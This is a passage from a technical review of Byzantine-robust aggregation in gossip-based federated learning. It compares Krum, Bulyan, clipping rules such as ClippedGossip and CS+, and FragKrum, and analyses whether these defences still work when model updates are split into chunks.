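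Fang and colleagues prove that under BALANCE, each honest node's model approaches the neighbourhood of a minimum or, for functions with many minima, of a point where the gradient is zero. The proof requires that honest nodes remain connected to one another and that their gradients are unbiased estimates of the same true gradient, which amounts to IID data. The neighbourhood can be very large. For functions with many minima, the bound on the squared gradient includes a term that never shrinks. With the settings of the MNIST tests, this term equals 2,000 times the product of the maximum allowed gradient length and the maximum allowed model length. Since the proof already assumes a limit on gradient length, the bound adds information only if that limit is more than 2,000 times the limit on model length, so the evidence that BALANCE works in practice comes from its experiments.

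### Clipping instead of selecting

Selection is all or nothing, which is what cut the dumbbell in two. ClippedGossip, the method that He and colleagues propose, listens to every neighbour but limits how far each can pull:

new *w*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ + Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ · clip(*w*ⱼ − *w*ᵢ, *τ*), where clip(*z*, *τ*) = *z* · min(1, *τ*/‖*z*‖).

Here *a*ᵢⱼ is the weight of neighbour *j*, and *τ* is the clipping threshold. Clipping leaves differences shorter than *τ* unchanged and shrinks longer ones to length *τ* without changing their direction. If a node gives each of six neighbours and itself a weight of 1/7, one Byzantine neighbour can move its model by at most *τ*/7 per round. An honest neighbour with unusual data also loses some influence but still contributes. On the dumbbell without attackers, ClippedGossip came closest to plain averaging. He and colleagues also tested better-connected graphs with two attackers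 and nine or ten honest nodes, using non-IID data. ClippedGossip performed best under all the attacks they tried, and the geometric median came second. They left Krum out of these tests because it usually did worse than the geometric median.

The weak point is the choice of *τ*. If it is too large, attackers gain influence, and if it is too small, honest models stop mixing. The threshold in the theory depends on the distances to the honest neighbours, but a node cannot tell which neighbours are honest. In their experiments, He and colleagues set *τ* from the distances to the closest neighbours, a rule that the proof does not cover.

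Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, close this gap with a framework called F-RG:

new *w*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ − *s* · *F*(*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ for every neighbour *j*).

*F* is any robust substitute for a sum, and *s* is a step size. It matters that *F* aggregates the differences between the neighbours' models and the node's own. A robust average of the neighbours' models themselves would give a biased estimate of the network's average on a sparse graph, because each neighbourhood has its own mix of data.

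When a node expects at most *f* Byzantine neighbours and weights all links equally, an *F* that drops the *f* longest differences and sums the rest gives a selection rule similar to UBAR's first stage. An *F* that clips the differences gives a rule of the same form as ClippedGossip. Gaucher and colleagues recommend CS+, which sets the clipping threshold to the 2*f*-th longest difference. If *f* = 1 and the six differences have lengths 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1,000, the threshold is 5, so the attacker's difference is clipped to the length of the farthest honest neighbour's. A node can compute this threshold without knowing which neighbours are honest, but it still needs a value for *f*.

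### How many Byzantine neighbours a graph can tolerate

No aggregation rule can make up for a badly connected graph. He et al. prove this with two groups of nodes, A and B, that share one link, and a Byzantine node with a link to each group. Every node holds a number, and the honest nodes try to agree on the average. All of group A hold 0. In one scenario, all of B also hold 0, but the Byzantine node pretends to speak for another group just like B whose members hold 1. In the other, B's nodes hold 1, and the Byzantine node pretends to speak for a group that holds 0. The correct average is 0 in the first scenario and 0.5 in the second. Group A receives the same messages in both, so any rule must give a badly wrong answer in at least one, however large the groups are.

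Gaucher and colleagues turn this into a numerical limit. They measure connectivity by the algebraic connectivity *λ*₂ of the honest nodes' graph. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each node's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for each linked pair. It is zero if the graph falls into separate pieces and grows as the pieces become harder to separate. They call a method robust if it leaves the honest models closer to their original average than they were before, measured by the mean squared distance. With equal weight on every link and at most *f* Byzantine neighbours for any honest node:

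- if 2*f* ≥ *λ*₂, no method can guarantee robustness on every graph with those values of *f* and *λ*₂;
- if 4*f* < *λ*₂, CS+ is robust on every such graph.

Between the two conditions, clipping works if the node knows which neighbours are honest. Whether a practical rule can do the same is an open question. In a complete graph, where every node links to every other, *λ*₂ equals the number of honest nodes. The conditions then mean that fewer than a third of all nodes may be Byzantine for any method, and fewer than a fifth for CS+. Applied to other graphs, the same conditions give very different limits:

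| Graph of honest nodes | *λ*₂ | Largest *f* not ruled out | Largest *f* with the CS+ guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 nodes, all linked to one another | 20 | 9 | 4 |
| Ring of 20 nodes, each linked to the nearest 8 | 2.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Two complete groups of 10 with one link between them | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |

Nodes on the ring have nearly as many neighbours as those in the two groups, but information crosses the ring far more easily. Extra honest neighbours raise the limit only if they also raise *λ*₂. He and colleagues therefore recommend adding random links, because a few of them can connect distant parts of a network.

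These are worst-case limits. A method may still work on a particular graph that exceeds them, especially if the nodes have similar data and depend little on one another. The guarantee for CS+ also covers only a single averaging step. On the complete graph with 20 honest nodes and *f* = 2, one step at the largest permitted step size cuts the mean squared distance from the original average to 40% or less. Repeated steps bring the honest nodes into agreement, but small biases add up, and the bound allows the squared distance between the final value and the original average to reach about three times the initial spread. This notion of robustness is modest because a stricter one would require too many nodes. If the honest models had to stay within the range that their starting points span in all *d* dimensions, iterative methods would need at least (*d* + 2) · *f* + 1 nodes, which is over a million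 for one attacker and a model with a million parameters.

Attackers can exploit the graph's connectivity. In the Dissensus attack of He and colleagues, a Byzantine neighbour sends a model that cancels the honest neighbours' pull on the receiver, so the receiver's model stays apart from theirs. Gaucher and colleagues add an attack that finds where the graph is most weakly connected and pushes the two sides in opposite directions. On MNIST, with *λ*₂ = 16, this attack disrupted ClippedGossip and the rule that drops the largest differences more than Dissensus did, while CS+ performed well.

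### Krum and the trimmed mean in gossip

Fang and colleagues tested the older rules with complete models when they evaluated BALANCE. They simulated 20 nodes, four of them Byzantine, with ten neighbours each. About 80% of each node's MNIST images came from one class, and every node kept half of its own model in each round. The table gives the error rate, in per cent, of the worst honest node after 2,000 rounds, averaged over ten runs.

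| Rule | No attack | Gaussian noise | Krum attack | Trim attack | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10 | 90 | 91 | 91 | 90 |
| Krum | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 90 |
| Trimmed mean | 11 | 11 | 82 | 81 | 49 |
| Median | 14 | 15 | 52 | 63 | 45 |
| UBAR | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 90 |

A node that trained alone had an error of up to 29%, so a higher error means collaboration did harm. Krum's error stayed well below 29% under six of the seven attacks tested. One of the six was a backdoor attack, which succeeded 1% of the time against Krum, 72% against the trimmed mean and 100% against plain averaging. Under the seventh, the Feature attack, which poisons the training data, Krum did no better than guessing.

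This is almost the reverse of what happened with a server. The attack on Krum is the optimised one from *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, which had hurt Krum far more than the trimmed mean or the median when a server did the aggregation. The two set-ups differ in too many ways to attribute the improvement to gossip itself. Each node gives its own model half the weight when it updates, which probably contributes, because a bad choice by Krum then replaces only half of the node's model. Fang and colleagues report that when nodes instead treat their own model as another candidate, existing robust rules lead to high error rates even without an attacker.

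Krum and the trimmed mean also had an advantage because the tests gave each node the exact share of its neighbours that were Byzantine, which a real node would have to guess. But the strongest attack tested was designed to defeat BALANCE, so Krum's 14% error under it does not show how Krum would perform against an attack adapted to Krum.

A second set of tests runs the same rules with a server and in gossip. *Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning* (Cajaraville-Aboy, Fernández-Vilas and colleagues, 2024) used 20 nodes, two of them Byzantine, with IID MNIST data and ten rounds of training. In gossip, each node exchanged models with its eight nearest neighbours in a ring, and Krum allowed for two of them being Byzantine. Under five of the six attacks, Krum's accuracy stayed above 94% even at honest nodes with two Byzantine neighbours. Those nodes reached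 about 94% without any attack, so the five attacks barely reduced their accuracy.

The exception was an attack in which Byzantine nodes send the honest average multiplied by −0.5, much like the attack in *Fall of Empires*. With a server, Krum's accuracy was 96.1%. In gossip, it was also 96.1% at nodes without Byzantine neighbours, but 11.6% at nodes with one and 10.2% with two. Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues explain that the malicious model's norm is not unusually large, so it cannot be detected from distances.

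The starting points probably matter as well. The nodes in this test initialised their models at random and without coordination. Two unrelated random vectors of length 1 have a squared distance of about 2. The average of many such vectors is close to zero, so the attacker's model, which is that average reversed and halved, is at a squared distance of only about 1 from every honest model. Krum would then select it over any honest model, even if a node receives just one copy. This weakness does not exist when all nodes start from the same model, as they do with a server and did in the main BALANCE tests.

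Multi-Krum, which here averaged two of the eight models, lost much less accuracy under the same attack. Its accuracy was 95.3% at nodes with one Byzantine neighbour and 87.1% at those with two, its worst result in the study. The trimmed mean fell to about 11% under heavy noise and under a reversed average multiplied by 100, although it had resisted both with a server. The settings may explain this failure. The rule removed 10% of the values at each end, which is two out of 20 at the server but 0.8 out of eight in gossip, and rounding 0.8 down to zero would mean that no values were removed.

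Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues propose WFAgg, which combines three filters. The first measures each model's distance from the median of the received models, the second compares directions, and the third checks for abrupt changes in a neighbour's behaviour between rounds. A model must pass at least two of them. WFAgg's accuracy never fell below 94.7% in these tests. It also kept honest models closer together than Multi-Krum did, because neighbouring nodes often selected different models under Krum and Multi-Krum. The tests all used IID data, where a node loses little by rejecting an honest neighbour.

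Guo and colleagues tested gossip versions of Krum and Bulyan with 30 honest nodes and IID data. Without attackers, Bulyan trained as well as plain averaging, while Krum did poorly on CIFAR-10 in larger networks. When half of all nodes were Byzantine, both rules failed against the one-parameter attack from the Bulyan paper and UBAR did not, but neither Krum nor Bulyan is guaranteed to work with that many attackers. As printed in the paper, the formula for the Krum variant also counts four more neighbours in each score than the original, so this change may explain some of its failures. Combining the models took 4.4 seconds per round with Krum and 16.2 with Bulyan, compared with 0.55 for UBAR, which computes only the distances from a node's own model.

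To defend against backdoors, Syros and colleagues adapted the trimmed mean and ordinary clipping to gossip, but found that both gave limited protection. Their alternative clips neighbours' updates and the node's own update with separate thresholds, so that the node's own training counts for more. They report that this stopped the backdoor without lowering accuracy.

### Failures that do not need chunks

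Several failures that one might attribute to chunking therefore also occur when every neighbour sends a complete model. Krum can pick a malicious model that a server would have rejected. Filters can exclude honest nodes whose data differ, and a node cannot tell how many of its neighbours are Byzantine. If Krum fails in an experiment on chunked gossip, the result is little evidence about the effect of chunking unless the same attack has also been run on complete models, with the same number of neighbours and the same starting points.

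In practice, Krum can work without every node's update in one place, so the first premise of the argument against Krum and Bulyan is also too strong. With eight to ten complete models, Krum withstood most of the attacks in two studies, and Multi-Krum never collapsed in the one that tested it. Both studies used small, fairly well-connected networks and an easy data set, and the nodes had good estimates of the number of attackers.

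Defences that use a node's own model as the reference have a further advantage when the models it receives are missing parameters. The node has all of its own parameters, so it can measure or clip the difference between any chunk it receives and the same positions in its own model.

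## Applying a defence chunk by chunk

The usual argument against Krum and Bulyan in chunked gossip assumes, among other things, that both rules need every parameter of each update. To test this assumption alone, suppose that all nodes cut their updates at the same places and that, for each chunk, some computer holds every node's version of it and possibly nothing else. That computer can run an aggregation rule on the *n* versions, and joining the results for all chunks gives a complete vector. If this vector always equals the rule's output on complete updates, the rule does not need complete updates.

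García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025), in *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance*, write the chunk-by-chunk version of a rule *F* as

*LF*(*V*₁, …, *V*ₙ) = ( *F*(chunk 1 of *V*₁, …, chunk 1 of *V*ₙ), …, *F*(chunk *k* of *V*₁, …, chunk *k* of *V*ₙ) ).

Their chunks are the layers of a neural network, but the definition applies to any division of the model into chunks. A rule splits exactly if *LF* and *F* always give the same result.

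### Which rules split

Coordinate-wise rules can be applied chunk by chunk without changing the result, because they never combine information from different parameters. A computer that holds only the first thousand parameters gets the same result for them as a server that holds a million. The median takes the middle one of the *n* values for a parameter, or the average of the middle two if *n* is even. The trimmed mean drops a few of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) points out that the two rules coincide when there are four values and one is dropped at each end.

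*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) proposes another rule of this kind, which averages the *n* − *f* values closest to the median. Bulyan's second stage works similarly and also splits if every chunk uses the same selection of nodes. The first stage makes that selection, and it does not split if it uses Krum.

The squared distances in Krum add up across chunks. But Krum then sorts them, ignores the largest and picks the candidate with the lowest total, and each of these steps can give a different result on a chunk than on the full update. The geometric median has a similar problem because it depends on distances between whole vectors.

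Some defences use cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and runs from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. Suppose a node's own update is (10, 1), a neighbour's is (1, 10), and each number is a chunk. The similarity is 1 in both chunks but only about 0.2 for the whole vectors, so a filter that requires at least 0.5 would accept both chunks but reject the complete update. If the updates were instead (3, 1) and (3, −1), the similarity would be 0.8 for the whole vectors but −1 in the second chunk, so the same filter would accept the complete update but reject that chunk.

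| Rule or test | Splits exactly? | What one chunk lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, median, trimmed mean | yes | nothing |
| Bulyan's second stage | yes, for a given selection | the selection |
| Bulyan's first stage with Krum | no | distances between whole vectors |
| Krum, Multi-Krum, geometric median | no | distances between whole vectors |
| Cosine similarity | no | the whole dot product and lengths |
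| Norm clipping | no | the length of the whole difference |
| Loss test, as in UBAR | no | a complete model to test |

A rule that splits exactly gives the same result on chunks as on complete updates, but it may be a weak defence in both cases. *SpectralKrum* (2025) describes how an attacker can evade coordinate-wise rules by making small changes to every parameter, which add up to a large shift.

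The error of whole-vector rules also grows with dimension. *Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) compares the theoretical errors for *d* parameters, with noise *σ* in each and a share *ε* of bad nodes. Up to constants, the error is *εσ*√*d* for the median, *σ*√*d* for Bulyan and *nσ*√*d* for Krum. In *SpectralKrum*'s tests, Krum on full updates averaged 26–28% accuracy across attacks, less than the coordinate-wise median.

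### Clipping each chunk

If a node applies norm clipping with a limit *t* to each of *k* chunks, rather than to the whole difference, the squared lengths of the chunks can add up to *k* · *t*², so the whole change can reach

√(*k* · *t*²) = *t* · √*k*.

An attacker that uses the full allowance in every chunk can therefore move the model four times as far as under whole-vector clipping with 16 chunks, and ten times as far with 100 chunks.

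Lowering the limit for each chunk to *t*/√*k* restores the original bound, but it can shrink honest differences that are spread unevenly across chunks. An honest difference of length *t* that lies entirely in one of 16 chunks would shrink to a quarter of its length, whereas whole-vector clipping would leave it unchanged. Clipping by chunk can also change a vector's direction. For example, if each number is a chunk and the limit for each chunk is 1, the difference (6, 0.5) becomes (1, 0.5).

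The factor √*k* does not arise if the limit is a fraction *c* of the length of the node's own parameters, as in BALANCE. If a node applies this test to each chunk, the squared length of every accepted difference is at most *c*² times that of the node's own chunk. Summing over the chunks gives the original whole-model limit. However, the test is stricter on individual chunks. If a chunk's parameters are mostly near zero, the limit allows hardly any difference, so a node may reject an honest neighbour's copy of that chunk every time.

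### Krum on five candidates

A small example shows how Krum changes when applied chunk by chunk. Nodes A to E each send two parameters, *x* and *y*, and E is Byzantine. With *n* = 5 and *f* = 1, Krum scores each candidate by summing the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours.

| Node | *x* | *y* | Score on both | Score on *x* alone | Score on *y* alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 9.42 | 4.61 | 1.45 |
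| B | 1 | 0 | 7.02 | **1.81** | 2.65 |
| C | 1.9 | 1.1 | **6.44** | 2.50 | 0.82 |
| D | 3.2 | 3.3 | 18.46 | 6.53 | 6.10 |
| E (Byzantine) | 10 | 1.2 | 116.27 | 111.85 | **0.65** |

On whole vectors, Krum picks C and returns (1.9, 1.1). If each parameter is a separate chunk, it picks B for *x* and E for *y* and returns (1, 1.2), a vector that nobody sent. Krum picks E's value for *y* because it is between C's and A's and close to C's. E's value of 10 for *x*, which ruled it out when Krum compared whole vectors, doesn't affect the choice of *y*.

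This does no harm here, because the patchwork lies 0.66 from the honest nodes' average of (1.525, 1.6), compared with 0.63 for C. E's 1.2 is well within the range of honest values for *y*, so an honest node could have sent it. The coordinate-wise median would return (1.9, 1.2), which contains the same Byzantine value.

If E sends (10, 3.2) instead, Krum on whole vectors still picks C, but Krum on *y* alone again picks E, with a score of 1.45 against 1.70 for D. The output is (1, 3.2), with a *y* twice the honest average. E's *y* is no more extreme than D's, but an attacker can push in the same direction every round, while honest errors tend to cancel.

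A more careful attacker would not send *x* = 10. If E sends (3.1, 3.2), close to the honest outlier D, its score on whole vectors is 5.87, and Krum picks it even without chunking. Choosing by chunk therefore mainly removes protection against attackers whose other chunks would expose them.

### When a patchwork is harmless

A parameter's effect depends on the other parameters, so chunks that are each reasonable may not work when combined. For example, a model with two parameters, *u* and *v*, might multiply its input by *u* · *v*. One honest node has (2, ½) and another has (½, 2), and both leave the input unchanged. Combining *u* from the first node with *v* from the second gives a model that multiplies the input by four. Averaging the two models does not solve this problem, since it gives (1.25, 1.25), which multiplies the input by about 1.56.

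The danger is smaller if all nodes start from the same model and train briefly. Their parameters then differ so little that the combined effect of the differences on the model's error is close to the sum of their separate effects, and a mixture of honest chunks should behave much like an honest model. In gossip, however, models may have drifted apart or even started from unrelated random values. Krum on whole vectors at least returns a complete model that some node has trained.

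Choosing each chunk separately also changes how often Byzantine parameters get through. Suppose four of 20 candidates are Byzantine but indistinguishable from honest ones, so Krum has a 20% chance of picking one of them. On whole vectors, a Byzantine model then replaces everything in about one round in five. With ten chunks and independent choices, an average of two chunks per round come from Byzantine nodes, and the chance of at least one is 89%. The average share of Byzantine parameters is the same, but fewer get through at a time and they do so in more rounds. This could obstruct a backdoor that needs three particular chunks to arrive together, because the chance that all three get through in a given round falls from 20% to 0.8%. These figures assume that attackers use no strategy, but they can improve their odds by sending updates similar to one another.

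Choosing by chunk has a clear advantage when the bad values are spread over many senders. Xie and colleagues study a failure model in which up to *f* of the values for each parameter are bad, and the bad values can come from different nodes for different parameters, as could happen if network links corrupt data. They prove that no rule that always returns one of its candidates can guarantee resilience under this model. For instance, if 20 nodes each send 20 chunks and a different chunk is corrupt in each node's update, Krum on whole updates must return one with a corrupt chunk. When Krum is applied to each chunk separately, only one of the 20 copies it chooses from is corrupt.

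Xie and colleagues also prove that the coordinate-wise median is resilient in this model if fewer than half the values for each parameter are bad and √(*n* − *f*) · √*d* · *σ* < ‖*g*‖, where *g* is the true gradient. For ten nodes and *f* = 2, the factor before √*d* · *σ* is about 2.8, compared with 6 in Krum's condition. *Phocas* (2018) proves that the trimmed mean is resilient to this kind of failure.

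Bulyan loses less than Krum when it runs on each chunk. Its first stage may reject a node in one chunk and accept it in another, so the result can differ from running Bulyan on whole updates. But the second stage only needs bad copies to be a minority of those selected. If each chunk has at least 4*B* + 3 copies, at most *B* of them bad, the median of the selected values still lies within the honest range for every parameter, even if the selected nodes differ from chunk to chunk.

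### Krum's guarantee after the cut

García-Márquez and colleagues prove that applying an (*α*, *f*)-Byzantine-resilient rule chunk by chunk is also resilient, provided the rule is resilient on every chunk. The angle *α* for the whole update is the largest of the chunks' angles. They also argue that splitting the update can improve Krum's guarantee. In Krum's theorem, sin *α* = *η* · √*d* · *σ* / ‖*g*‖, so a chunk with fewer parameters should have a smaller angle.

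Each chunk contains only part of the gradient as well as part of the noise. If both are spread evenly over *k* chunks, √*d* and ‖*g*‖ shrink by the same factor √*k*, and the angle stays the same. If they are spread unevenly, the ratio of noise to gradient is higher in the worst chunk than in the whole vector. For example, with ten nodes and *f* = 2, *η* is 6. If the gradient has length 10 and the whole noise √*d* · *σ* is 1.5, Krum's condition holds, because 6 · 1.5 = 9 is less than 10. If the vector is split into two halves with equal noise, about 1.06 each, the condition requires a gradient length above 6.4 in each half. A half with gradient length 9 meets the condition, but the other half, with length 4.4, does not and so has no guarantee of its own.

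The bound on the joined vector survives, though. Krum's proof puts the expected output for each chunk within *η* times that chunk's noise of the true gradient, whether or not the noise condition holds. Adding the squared errors over all chunks gives the same limit as before:

*η*² · (*d*/*k*) · *σ*² + … + *η*² · (*d*/*k*) · *σ*² = *η*² · *d* · *σ*².

So if at most *f* copies of each chunk are bad, cutting the vector into chunks doesn't change this bound on the complete vector. The same tradeoff appears in the one-parameter attack from the Bulyan paper. If an attacker could hide a change of about 10 in one parameter of the whole vector, cutting the vector into 16 chunks lowers the limit to about 2.5 in one parameter per chunk, but the attacker can make such a change in all 16 chunks.

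### How visible an attack is in one chunk

A chunk contains less evidence of an attack than a whole update, but also less noise. The following calculation compares the two effects and does not come from a published source. It assumes that each honest node's value for a parameter equals a common centre plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation *σ*, independent across nodes and parameters. The *d* parameters are split equally into *k* chunks of *m* = *d*/*k* parameters. An attacker adds a fixed shift of length *S* to an otherwise honest update, and a defender measures the squared distance between that update and an honest one.

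For two honest copies of a chunk, the difference in each parameter has variance 2*σ*². Their squared distance therefore averages 2*mσ*² and has a standard deviation of *σ*² · √(8*m*). If the part of the shift in this chunk has length *s*, it adds *s*² to the average. The attack's visibility, in standard deviations of the honest distance, is

*s*² / (*σ*² · √(8*m*)).

For the whole vector, *s* = *S* and *m* = *d*. If the attacker spreads the shift evenly across the *k* chunks, each chunk contains *S*²/*k* of its squared length, but the noise term falls only by a factor of √*k*, so the shift is √*k* times harder to detect in one chunk. If the attacker puts the entire shift into one chunk, the signal there stays at *S*² while the noise term falls by a factor of √*k*, so the shift is √*k* times easier to detect.

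The table gives the figures for a million parameters, *σ* = 0.01 and *S*² = 1.41. Spread evenly, this shift changes each parameter by about an eighth of the noise.

| What the defender compares | Honest squared distance | Added by the attack | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 200 ± 0.28 | 1.41 | 5 standard deviations |
| One of 16 chunks, shift spread evenly | 12.5 ± 0.07 | 0.09 | 1.25 standard deviations |
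| One of 16 chunks, whole shift in this chunk | 12.5 ± 0.07 | 1.41 | 20 standard deviations |

At 5 standard deviations, the attack stands out. At 1.25, roughly one honest copy in ten is at least as far away, so a defender that rejects at this level also discards much honest work. A defender that could add up one sender's distances across all 16 chunks would recover the full 5 standard deviations. An attacker who knows that the defender judges each chunk alone can double the length of an evenly spread shift before it is as visible in a chunk as the original was in the whole vector. Visibility depends on the square of the length, so doubling the length quadruples the visibility in each chunk, from 1.25 to 5 standard deviations.

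How a system cuts its models affects how easily a defence can detect an attack. With contiguous slices, an attack on a single layer may fall into one slice, where it is easy to detect. Shatter and DivShare use random chunks, which spread the same attack over all of them. With *k* = 16 chunks, the attack's visibility in any one chunk drops from 20 standard deviations to 1.25, a factor of *k* rather than √*k*.

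In practice, errors in different parameters are often correlated, so a vector contains fewer independent errors than parameters. Honest gossip models also differ in ways that affect all their chunks at once, for example because one node has trained for longer. If such differences dominate, the honest distance fluctuates in proportion to *m* instead of √*m*, and an evenly spread shift is about as visible in a chunk as in the whole vector.

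Splitting updates into chunks offers little protection against the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, which shifts every parameter slightly. On average, the malicious update is equally close to the honest ones in every chunk, relative to how far the honest ones are from one another. Smaller chunks only make the outcome more random.

### FragKrum

Feng and colleagues include a chunk-by-chunk version of Krum, called FragKrum, in UnlinkableDFL. It suits a system without sender names because Krum's score depends only on distances. In every round, each node applies it to a pool of its own chunks and those it has received:

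1. Remove duplicate chunks from the pool, identified by a chunk identifier or by a hash, a short fingerprint of the content.
2. For each position, collect the *n* available copies and give each a score: the sum of the squared distances to its *n* − *B* − 2 nearest neighbours, where *B* is the Byzantine bound for that chunk.
3. Write the copy with the lowest score into the new model.
4. Where no copies are available for a position, keep the node's old values.

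A node cannot estimate *B* from an anonymous pool, so the operator sets it from an assumed share of attackers. *B* counts copies rather than nodes, so if an attacker can deliver three different versions of the same chunk, all three count towards the bound. A node could compare hashes to remove identical copies, which otherwise improve each other's scores, but attackers can evade this by altering each copy slightly.

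FragKrum's theorem requires *n* > 2*B* + 2 and at most *B* bad copies. Let *δ* be the honest diameter, the largest distance between any two honest copies of the chunk. Then the copy that FragKrum selects has an honest copy within a squared distance of

(*n* − *B* − 2) / (*n* − 2*B* − 2) · *δ*².

The proof is a counting argument. At least *n* − *B* copies are honest, so every honest copy has at least *n* − *B* − 1 honest neighbours, all within *δ*. Its score covers *n* − *B* − 2 neighbours and is therefore at most (*n* − *B* − 2) · *δ*². The winner's score cannot be higher. At most *B* of the neighbours in the winner's score are bad, so at least *n* − 2*B* − 2 are honest. The nearest of these is no farther from the winner than their average distance, which gives the bound.

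For *n* = 20 and *B* = 4, the factor is 14/10 = 1.4, so the selected copy lies within about 1.2 honest diameters of an honest copy. For *B* = 8, the largest value allowed with 20 copies, the factor is 10/2 = 5, and the distance bound rises to about 2.2 diameters.

Unlike Krum's original theorem, this one does not require honest nodes to estimate the same gradient. But if their models have drifted apart, *δ* is large and the bound allows a correspondingly bad choice. The theorem also covers only one chunk in one round. Feng and colleagues prove a convergence result for averaging chunks but not for FragKrum.

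Adding the bounds for separate chunks gives a weaker bound than the same proof would give for whole vectors. In the five-node example, each bound is twice the largest squared distance between honest nodes. That squared distance is 10.24 in *x*, between A and D, and 10.89 in *y*, between B and D, so the two bounds add up to about 42.3. For whole vectors it is 15.73, between B and D, and the bound is about 31.5. The nearest honest copy may also belong to a different node in each chunk, so the joined result may not be close to any single honest model.

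### Tests with layers as chunks

FragKrum withstood most of the corrupted updates in its own tests. García-Márquez and colleagues compared whole updates with pieces more directly, in experiments with a server, by running each rule both on complete models and layer by layer. Most tests used 200 nodes, but the non-IID version of CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, used 1,800. Each of those nodes held pictures of one person, and the model had to recognise smiles. In the non-IID version of EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each node held one person's handwriting. Byzantine nodes trained on random labels for part of their data and multiplied their updates by the number of nodes.

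The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent, averaged over the last ten rounds. García-Márquez and colleagues use the name Bulyan for averaging the five models with the lowest Krum scores. This omits Bulyan's second stage, so the table lists it as Multi-Krum.

| Data | Krum, whole | Krum, by layer | Multi-Krum, whole | Multi-Krum, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.6 | 86.0 | 82.6 | 82.7 |
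| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 84.9 | 86.5 | 88.2 | 88.3 |
| EMNIST, non-IID | 90.3 | 92.7 | 92.9 | 93.2 |
| CelebA, non-IID | 72.3 | 84.1 | 82.9 | 75.7 |

Krum performed better on every data set when applied layer by layer. García-Márquez and colleagues attribute this to the unequal sizes of the layers. In their smaller network, the first dense layer has 1.6 million parameters and the first convolutional layer only about 600, so distances between whole models barely reflect differences in the convolutional layer. Applying Krum by layer compares the convolutional layers separately. The results also show that a model combining layers from different nodes can work well, at least when all nodes start each round from the same global model.

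Multi-Krum gained almost nothing from choosing by layer and lost seven points on CelebA. The medoid, which picks the candidate closest to all the others, also lost seven points there under attack, although it gained on CIFAR-10. Even without attackers, choosing by layer lowered accuracy on the non-IID CelebA data by one to two points for all three rules. Perhaps layers from nodes with very different data fit together less well, but there was no such drop on the non-IID EMNIST data.

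These tests are better evidence of how well models train under the rules than of how secure the rules are. Krum lost less than one percentage point under attack on all six data sets, probably because the attack multiplied the updates, which made them easy to recognise. The comparison includes none of the attacks designed to defeat Krum.

The largest improvements came from replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. On CIFAR-10 under attack, this raised Multi-Krum's accuracy from 82.6% to 94.6%, while also treating layers separately gave 94.3%. Cosine distance ignores length, so the server first clips long updates to the median length. Without this step, it might accept an enormous update that pointed in a normal direction.

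Choosing updates layer by layer can still fail against a more targeted attack. In *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2023), a backdoor confined to a few layers succeeded 52% to 95% of the time against layer-by-layer Multi-Krum.

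## How many copies of each chunk a defence needs

A rule that runs separately on each chunk needs enough copies of that chunk, but it doesn't need the rest of the senders' models. A defence can therefore work even if a node in chunked gossip doesn't receive every update, or every parameter of the updates it does receive. This incomplete view is the third premise of the usual argument against Krum and Bulyan.

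To tolerate *B* bad copies of a chunk, Krum needs at least 2*B* + 3 copies in total and Bulyan at least 4*B* + 3. With one bad copy, Krum needs five copies and Bulyan seven, while the coordinate-wise median needs three. At least *B* + 3 of the copies must be honest for Krum and 3*B* + 3 for Bulyan, counting the receiver's own chunk as honest.

### Three neighbours and three chunks

Suppose every node has three neighbours and splits its model into the same thirds. In each round, it sends each neighbour a different third, assigned at random. Each node therefore sends out its whole model once per round, so this is full sharing. A receiver gets one third from each neighbour, but the neighbours choose independently, so it may get the same third more than once. The chance that none of them sends it a given parameter is (2/3)³, or about 30%.

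| Neighbours that send a given parameter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 44% | 22% | 4% |

A node has at most four copies of any parameter, including its own. That is too few to meet Krum's or Bulyan's condition for tolerating one bad candidate. The median requires three copies, which a node has for only 26% of the parameters.

Learning needs far fewer copies than defence does. The convergence bound that Feng and colleagues prove for averaging chunks gets worse when a node receives no copy of some parameters, but it sets no minimum number of copies. In their tests of UnlinkableDFL on MNIST with 32 nodes, accuracy fell only from 92.9% to 91.0% when nodes sent a tenth of their slices. Traffic fell from about 54 slices per node per round to 6.6. The model had seven slices, so if the traffic figures count each slice once, the average number of copies received per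 slice fell from nearly eight to about one, which is far too few for Krum.

More neighbours raise the count. If each neighbour sends one random chunk out of *k*, a node needs 4*k* neighbours to receive four copies of each chunk on average, the minimum for Krum with one bad copy. Bulyan needs 6*k*. But an average of four leaves many chunks with fewer, as a binomial calculation shows:

| Chunks per model | Neighbours for an average of four received copies | Chance that a chunk arrives in fewer than four | Neighbours needed to cut that chance to 5% |
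|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 39% | 21 |
| 10 | 40 | 42% | 76 |
| 16 | 64 | 43% | 122 |

Smaller chunks increase the number of neighbours and messages, but not the amount of data a node must receive. Four copies of every chunk add up to four complete models, whatever the chunk size.

### Copies in Shatter and DivShare

Shatter uses virtual nodes to overcome the shortage of neighbours. Each of a node's *k* virtual nodes exchanges chunks with *r* others, which gives the node *r* copies of each parameter on average. With the default *k* = *r* = 8, a node has nine copies on average, including its own. That is enough for Krum to tolerate three bad copies, or for Bulyan to tolerate one.

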